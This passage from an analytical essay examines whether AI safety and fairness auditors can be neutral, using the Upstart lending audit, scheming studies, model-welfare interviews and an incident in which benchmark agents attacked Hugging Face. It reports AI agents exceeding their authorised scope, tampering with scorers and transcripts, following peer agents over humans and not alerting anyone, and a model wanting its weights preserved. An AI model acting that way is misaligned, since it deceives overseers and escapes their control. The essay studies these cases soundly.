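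Rotation would reduce the pressure to protect future access, since an auditor who can't return for several years has less to gain by being agreeable. Gujarat's old rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, but the reports were still false, probably because another plant would always hire a lenient firm. In the United States, three former heads of the financial markets regulator spoke in favour of compulsory rotation around the time of the 2002 accounting reforms, but Congress didn't adopt it. In AI audits, rotation would sacrifice much of the auditor's knowledge of a company's systems. METR's understanding of Anthropic's systems, for example, has taken several reviews to build up.

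Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between a company and its auditor, and Brundage and colleagues want them for moves in both directions. A wait of a year or two would weaken the hope of an immediate job offer, though it would do little about friendships, and a long wait would exclude many of the people who know the technology best. The same principle could apply to whole organisations. If an evaluator had to wait two years before selling itself to a company it had assessed, or taking investment from that company, the talks between OpenAI and Goodfire would have been much less worrying.

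Auditors who are held liable can be fined, sued or stripped of their licence. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argue that penalties aren't the solution to the crisis in auditing, because people can't control their biases even when they try. The threat of a penalty can deter an auditor from lying, but it can't stop them from sincerely believing a convenient explanation.

In Gujarat, the regulator could already strike off an auditor for a false report, but it rarely had a second measurement to prove the report was false. Repeat checks would make penalties more credible in AI as well, and they wouldn't require hundreds of new auditors. Voluntary rules such as AEF-1 set minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, but no developer has yet agreed to routine repeat checks.

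## Can an auditor with its own view of AI risk be neutral?

An auditor who takes no fee, owns no shares and doesn't want to be invited back can still start an audit convinced of what is wrong with the model. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes external audits as a remedy for the subjectivity of developers who audit their own systems, but outside auditors are subjective too. Many of them took up the work because they were already worried about a particular danger.

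### Four auditors, four worries

METR warns in its mission statement that humanity "could lose control of AI systems that are broadly more capable than us". Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, which it considers the source of some of the most dangerous risks.

Civil-rights auditors look for discrimination. Stephen Hayes, a partner at the American law firm Relman Colfax, was on a team that carried out a civil-rights audit of Facebook. He also represents clients in discrimination cases and works on "increasing access to responsible credit for historically underserved populations", according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Stephen Hayes Bio* (2023).

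The nonprofit Eleos AI Research, whose concern is the least familiar, studies the "potential wellbeing and moral patienthood of AI systems", that is, whether a model might have interests that deserve moral consideration. Its founder, Robert Long, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people are bad at caring about such minds, especially when they can make a lot of money by not caring.

| Auditor | What it looks for | An audit it carried out | Main evidence |
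|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Loss of human control | The Hugging Face break-in, with Redwood Research | Transcripts and messages |
| Apollo Research | Covert misbehaviour | A study of several leading models, with OpenAI | Staged scenarios |
| Relman Colfax | Discrimination | The lending model of the company Upstart | Lending outcomes |
| Eleos AI Research | The possible welfare of the model | Claude Mythos Preview | Interviews with the model |

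Suppose a bank asked all four to examine an AI loan-approval agent that outsiders could not otherwise test. METR would probably ask whether the agent could escape the bank's control, Apollo whether it was hiding anything, Relman Colfax whether it rejected too many Black applicants, and Eleos whether the work was bad for the agent. All four reports could be accurate, and the bank could still advertise only the most flattering one. A reader who wants to know whether the agent is "safe" needs to check which question the auditor asked.

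### From the method to the recommendation

Auditors cannot observe scheming directly, so they have to measure behaviour that may indicate it. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, Apollo and OpenAI's joint study ran models through dozens of scenarios and counted covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. This is a sensible measure, but an auditor has to judge why a model left something out before counting the omission as deliberate. An auditor who expects scheming may be quicker to decide that it was deliberate.

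The three accounts of this study also differ in tone. Digital Watch's headline announced "scheming behaviour in frontier AI models". Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes an assessment for "early signs of scheming". OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* stresses that there was "no evidence" that deployed models could suddenly start scheming in significantly harmful ways. These descriptions are compatible, but the headline alone will worry a reader much more than OpenAI's page alone.

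The dispute in the Upstart audit was about a threshold. Upstart's AI model assesses loan applications. In 2020 the company agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to appoint Relman Colfax as a "neutral, independent, third-party monitor". The contract, available from the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), required Relman Colfax to test whether the model harmed any legally protected group and, if it did, to find out whether less discriminatory practices could "maintain" the model's ability to predict.

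The model approved Black applicants significantly less often than non-Hispanic white applicants. Relman Colfax measured this gap without adjusting for legitimate differences in creditworthiness, and acknowledged that the gap alone did not show a legal violation. Under its method, though, such a gap triggered a search for a fairer model. An auditor mainly interested in accurate lending might have adjusted for creditworthiness first, found a smaller gap and not searched for a fairer model.

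Some of the audit's findings favored Upstart. The monitor found no difference in prices and no evidence that any variable served as a close proxy for race or another protected trait, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI and Fair Lending* (2024). But Relman Colfax (2024) also identified an alternative model that it believed would probably have been viable and would have caused fewer disparities. Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations but refused this one, saying it would make its models unacceptably less accurate. It offered its own alternative, which the monitor did not validate, and the parties reached an impasse.

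The lender and its monitor, Relman Colfax, disagreed about how close a fairer model's accuracy had to be to the existing model's. Suppose the existing model scores 80 on an accuracy test and the fairer one scores 79, but either score could easily be off by two points. A lender that insists on an equal score will reject the fairer model. Relman Colfax wanted to take the uncertainty into account, and might call this a tie. American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024) quotes the monitor's final report, which described the issue as "critical". It was critical because requiring exactly equal performance would rule out most fairer models.

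Relman Colfax's preference for fairness has a basis in American law, which requires a lender to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that reasonably meets its legitimate business needs. But the law doesn't define "reasonably" in terms of test scores, so the auditor had to use its own judgement.

Recommendations often match the auditor's line of work. After the Hugging Face break-in, Apollo Research argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem and that companies need embedded evaluators, a service it soon agreed to provide to OpenAI. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just...*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concluded from the same incident that OpenAI should first fix its containment and monitoring. Both recommendations may be right, but a company with a limited budget has to decide which to follow first.

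### Reading a motive from written reasoning

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thought the model behind the break-in "was doing what it was asked", and the cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward said much the same. On this view, OpenAI had given the model bad instructions. The LessWrong essay replied that the public prompts for ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, specify the target and the permitted method, so attacking another company could hardly count as following instructions. Its author thought the agents were trying to get a higher score, but had not seen OpenAI's actual prompt or the agents' reasoning, and asked OpenAI to publish both.

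The outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), had access to this evidence and confirmed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the instructions allowed only the intended method. They used AI classifiers to search samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". This is strong evidence that the agents were not simply obeying OpenAI. However, they may have been obeying one another, since they received assignments on the message board and could have taken these for instructions.

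The investigators also use the term "peer altruism", because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The reasoning they quote supports several interpretations. One agent described its help as altruistic. Another calculated that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero", so it would lose little by making a sacrifice. A third wrote, "We should obey collective." An auditor who fears that AI agents will band together against people may give the most weight to the first agent's reasoning, while an auditor who attributes the behavior to training may emphasize the third's.

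An AI agent working for the investigators also tagged the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. Each agent could have several tags, and the investigators did not have time to check the tags carefully.

*How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, went much further. It claimed that the vast majority of the agents "explicitly chose loyalty to other AI agents over humans" and unanimously decided against informing a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that had considered alerting humans. As far as their written reasoning shows, the others never thought of it, and so didn't decide against it. Their silence is still worrying, but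 the remedy may be different. If agents don't think of reporting a problem, or see no way to do so, a developer can train them to report and give them a channel.

People who agree about the motive can still disagree about how alarming it is. *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI...* describes the agents as score-seeking, meaning they pursued a high score regardless of instructions or side effects but had no long-term plan. Some observers found this reassuring. The essay argues for more concern, because a score-seeker only somewhat more capable than these agents might find that the most reliable way to get a high score is to take power away from the people who award it.

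A similar dispute arose over models that deliberately do badly on tests. In the comments on *Why did my model do that?*, the researchers distinguished a model that does badly to avoid consequences for its own deployment from one that acts on what it infers the user cares about, though both would get the same low score. One co-author later regretted wording a conclusion so strongly, and was less confident about OpenAI's o3 because the researchers didn't have its full chain of thought.

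An auditor with a strong hypothesis could make any result fit it. Apollo notes that visible misbehaviour is becoming rarer in leading models, and asks whether the models are becoming aligned or just better at doing what they think their grader rewards. The question is fair, but if an auditor took more misbehaviour as evidence of scheming and less as evidence of more skilful scheming, no result could change its mind. Apollo avoided this by comparing checkpoints of o3 in an experiment that could have counted against its suspicion.

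### How sure should an auditor be before raising the alarm?

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People need much better evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Deciding how bad a mistake would be is a moral judgement, so Rudner concluded that scientists make moral judgements as part of their science.

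The same argument applies to an auditor deciding whether to raise an alarm. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed danger. If the auditor raises the alarm, the expected cost is (1 − p)F, because the alarm is false only if the model is safe. If the auditor stays silent, the expected cost is pM. Raising the alarm is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as:

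p > F/(F + M)

Suppose two auditors read the evidence the same way and agree that the probability of danger is 20%. They disagree only about how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. The first thinks the two are equally bad, so M equals F, the threshold is 50%, and this auditor stays silent. The second thinks a missed danger is 19 times as bad, so the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, and this auditor raises the alarm. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, both auditors expect 0.8 units of harm from raising the alarm, but the first expects 0.2 from silence and the second expects 3.8.

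Readers can also use the formula to work out how an auditor weighs the two errors. An auditor whose threshold for raising the alarm is a probability of 1% is treating a missed danger as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and readers can decide whether they agree. The formula is too simple in some ways, since it assumes that an alarm prevents the harm. A false alarm may also lead people to ignore the next one, which is a reason to set F higher than the immediate damage to the company.

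Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He thought scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses. Other people should then decide what to do, because they use the same finding for different purposes and face different consequences. On this view, both auditors should publish "20%". A hospital might then refuse to use the model, while a video game company might go ahead.

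AI auditors should separate their estimate of a risk's probability from their opinion about what probability is acceptable, but they seldom do. METR, for example, agreed with Anthropic that the risk from several models was "low" or "very low", which mixes the two. One reader may take "very low" to mean one in a hundred, and another may take it to mean one in a million. Auditors may reasonably reply that they can't justify a precise number, but even a wide range would be more informative.

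Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, and so must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was good enough. Jeffrey could answer that a scientist can believe something to a degree of 20% without accepting a second claim about that degree.

Heather Douglas made a more practical objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Scientists have to classify their evidence before they can calculate any probability. She discussed studies of rats exposed to dioxin, in which pathologists looked at the same liver slides and disagreed about which showed cancer. A pathologist who counts every borderline slide as cancer will miss fewer dangers and raise more false alarms, and any probability calculated from the data will reflect that choice.

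The Hugging Face investigation had a similar problem. Wijk and colleagues report that at least 20% of the agents clearly expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts. That figure came from a classifier that had apparently interpreted the question quite narrowly. Earlier estimates were around 50%, using looser criteria that also covered some other ways of tampering with the scorer. A reader who sees only one of these figures is relying on someone else's decision about the borderline cases. The investigators published both, though they put the higher one in a footnote.

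Douglas later argued that values may legitimately influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but shouldn't take the place of evidence. An auditor with a threshold of 5% can therefore be neutral as long as it applies that threshold to every company. It stops being neutral if it uses 5% for a company it distrusts and 50% for one it admires, or if it raises its estimate from 3% to 20% because the danger would be terrible.

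### Asking a model about its own welfare

Assessments of model welfare severely test an auditor's neutrality because nobody knows whether models have any welfare. Anthropic published two outside assessments of Claude Mythos Preview that used very different methods. Eleos conducted 259 interviews with two intermediate snapshots of the model and also ran automated tests. A psychiatrist spent about 20 hours with an early snapshot, using a psychodynamic approach to look for unconscious patterns and emotional conflicts.

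Eleos found that the model spoke calmly about its short existence and lack of autonomy. It usually hedged its descriptions of feelings with phrases such as "something that functions like". The psychiatrist found a relatively healthy personality, but also loneliness, anxiety and a "compulsion to perform and earn its worth", and predicted that the model would carry distress and suppress it to perform well.

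The psychodynamic therapist and Eleos examined different snapshots of the model, so it may have changed between the assessments. But the difference in their findings is also roughly what you would expect from their methods. A psychodynamic therapist is trained to look for conflict beneath a calm surface, whereas Eleos relied mainly on what the model reported about itself. If the model has no feelings, both may have described a style of writing.

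Eleos checked the model's reports against its behaviour. The model tended to say that it preferred creative and complex tasks, but it didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones. This result weakens the case for treating a model's stated preferences as evidence of its welfare, and Eleos deserves credit for including it among its key findings.

Anthropic tested how much the model's answers depend on who seems to be asking. It asked Mythos Preview to choose between a measure for its own welfare and a small benefit to a user, such as saving a few hours. Asked neutrally, the model chose its own welfare 59% of the time. When the question appeared to come from Anthropic's model welfare team, the figure was 83%. With a note that training might lead models to undervalue their own welfare, it was 91%. (Anthropic swaps the last two figures in one sentence, but its main result and the pattern in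 other models point to this order.)

Repeating the question would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic asked each question 30 times with different wordings, and the model departed from its most common answer only 8% of the time. An auditor that always introduced itself as a welfare team would get consistent answers and might mistake them for reliable ones. The models Anthropic compared ranked in the same order under every framing, so "this model chooses its own welfare more often than that one" is a much safer finding than "this model chooses its own welfare 83% of the time".

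According to NYU (2025), Anthropic and Eleos had warned against taking similar evidence about Claude 4 at face value. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz says that enthusiasts who explore a model at length may mistake one of its many masks for its true self, and that Anthropic may mistakenly assume the true model appears when its own staff conduct an obvious welfare assessment. *Opus 4.7 Part 3* complains that a later Claude model answers welfare questions as if it had been trained to answer them. Eleos found that Mythos Preview's answers closely matched the description of Claude's nature in Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the character the company wants Claude to have. An auditor who interviews the model may therefore be hearing Anthropic's opinion.

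Auditors with different priorities could also draw opposite conclusions from the same answer. Mythos Preview told Eleos that it wanted to participate more in its own development and to have its weights preserved after retirement. Anthropic found in its tests that the model cared much more about both than earlier models did. A welfare auditor may see preferences that deserve consideration, and might recommend giving the model more say. An auditor worried about loss of control may see an early sign of a model that would resist being changed or shut down, and might recommend giving it less say.

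### Too close to the developers, or too hostile?

One criticism of safety evaluators is that they share a worldview with the companies they assess. Weedon (2025), who used to lead red-teaming at the games company Niantic, asks "Who decides what counts as evidence?" in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*. Weedon criticises a competition in which OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new vulnerabilities in two open-weight models. OpenAI asked for problems such as strategic deception, reward hacking and models that deliberately underperform, and did not emphasise harms already happening, such as images of child abuse, misinformation and emotional dependence on chatbots.

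Weedon was criticising OpenAI, not outside evaluators, but OpenAI's list overlaps heavily with what METR and Apollo study. If a company and its auditor both neglect a harm, the auditor's independence won't reveal it. METR also prototyped an approach in which developers plan safeguards to match their models' measured abilities, and it notes that many developers have since adopted policies built on this idea. METR might find it hard to conclude that the approach was a mistake.

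People also move between these groups. Bak-Coleman objects to the evaluators' shared staff and advisers, and MATS's *Dillon Plunkett* shows that Eleos's chief scientist was previously an Anthropic Fellow. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, is thanked for feedback in the LessWrong essay that disputed Stamos's view. This doesn't make the essay wrong, and the investigation later supported its account of the instructions. But none of the investigators was publicly inclined towards Stamos's view.

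The evaluators can reply that they share the developers' worries because the worries are well founded. In the Hugging Face break-in, agents did escape their developer's control, and an audit for racial bias wouldn't have found that. The evaluators can also reply that no organisation can study everything, so other auditors should cover other harms. That would be more convincing if those auditors had the same access, but none of OpenAI's first four embedded assessors specialises in discrimination.

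The opposite charge is that safety evaluators are hostile to the industry and exaggerate its dangers. In October 2025 David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to win regulation that suited it, and critics can extend that suspicion to evaluators who express similar fears. An organisation that exists to warn of catastrophe may find it hard to report that little is wrong. Some evaluators also campaign for policies. Apollo Research's *Our current policy positions*, for example, argues that evaluations alone can't assure the safety of an AI system, so a company that passed all of Apollo's tests would still not satisfy Apollo.

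By taking that position, Apollo also warns clients not to rely too heavily on what it sells, which a self-interested alarmist would be unlikely to do. METR's record also fits poorly with the charge of hostility, since it agreed in all five of its reviews of Anthropic that the risk was low. The Hugging Face report includes evidence in the agents' favour, which investigators who wanted only to frighten people could have left out. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the other agents for their consent. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access).

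Both charges could be partly true. An evaluator might be very strict about loss of control and still be lenient with a company that shares its fears, perhaps because it would rather see that company lead the industry than a careless one. Readers could detect this by comparing how the evaluator treats the same failing at two companies, but METR's reluctance to invite such comparisons makes this difficult.

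### What would keep an auditor's convictions in check?

If auditors fix their criteria in advance, they can't change them after seeing the result. The Upstart contract shows how precise the criteria have to be. It called for alternatives that would "maintain" the model's ability to predict, and more than three years later the parties were still arguing about what that required. If they had agreed at the start to accept a loss of, say, one point, they could have settled the question by measuring the loss. But auditors also need to be able to pursue findings they didn't expect. The Hugging Face investigators found the falsified transcripts only on their third visit. They could have defined "interest in tampering" before the search and labelled anything they discovered later as exploratory.

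Applying the same test to every company would expose favouritism, but it wouldn't expose a bias in the test itself, such as CAISI's choice to ask about the Chinese government's propaganda and no other government's. The results would also be misleading if one model recognised the test and another didn't.

Publishing dissent helps because a joint conclusion can hide wide disagreement. If three investigators put the probability of danger at 5%, 10% and 60%, their average is 25%, which none of them believes. Readers would want to know what the third investigator had seen. The evaluators' open letter asks for this kind of openness, and Upstart's audit is a decent example. The monitor and the company never agreed on the alternative model, but the public can see what each thought and where they disagreed.

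A company could also invite several auditors with different priorities. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, Anthropic noted that no single research team can explore all the useful ways of testing a model. But somebody has to decide what to do when the auditors disagree. Suppose five auditors each have a 50% chance of noticing a real danger and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, and that their mistakes are unrelated:

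| Rule | Chance of catching a real danger | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor decides | 50% | 10% |
| Act if any of the five raises the alarm | 97% | 41% |
| Act only if at least three do | 50% | Under 1% |

The choice of rule depends on how bad each of the two mistakes would be, so Rudner's problem applies to the whole group too. The figures also depend on the auditors making unrelated mistakes. Five auditors who trained together, read the same forums and fear the same danger will tend to miss the same things, so the other four may add little to the first. Adding a civil-rights lawyer or a sceptical security engineer could help more than adding a sixth expert on scheming, at least if the newcomer understood the system well enough to judge it.

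The philosopher Helen Longino based her account of objectivity on criticism of this kind. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argued that individual scientists can't free themselves of their background assumptions, partly because they don't notice them. A community can still be objective if people with different assumptions criticise one another effectively. This requires public forums for criticism, shared standards, a community that changes its beliefs in response, and a fair hearing for everyone qualified to take part.

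AI auditing meets some of these conditions. Forums, newsletters and the auditors' own reports carry plenty of criticism, and people sometimes respond to it, as when Anthropic revised its risk reports after METR's comments. AI auditing does less well on shared standards. Verma and colleagues list conflicting principles and a lack of standardised metrics among the obstacles to auditing AI. It does even less well at giving critics a fair hearing, because companies choose who sees the evidence. Stamos and the LessWrong essayist could argue publicly about the agents' motives, but they had to do so without the transcripts.

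OpenAI could have addressed this problem with fairly little effort by letting someone who shared Stamos's view read the same 100 agents' reasoning and independently classify their motives, using the investigators' definitions. Readers would then have known how many of the 100 the two sides agreed on.
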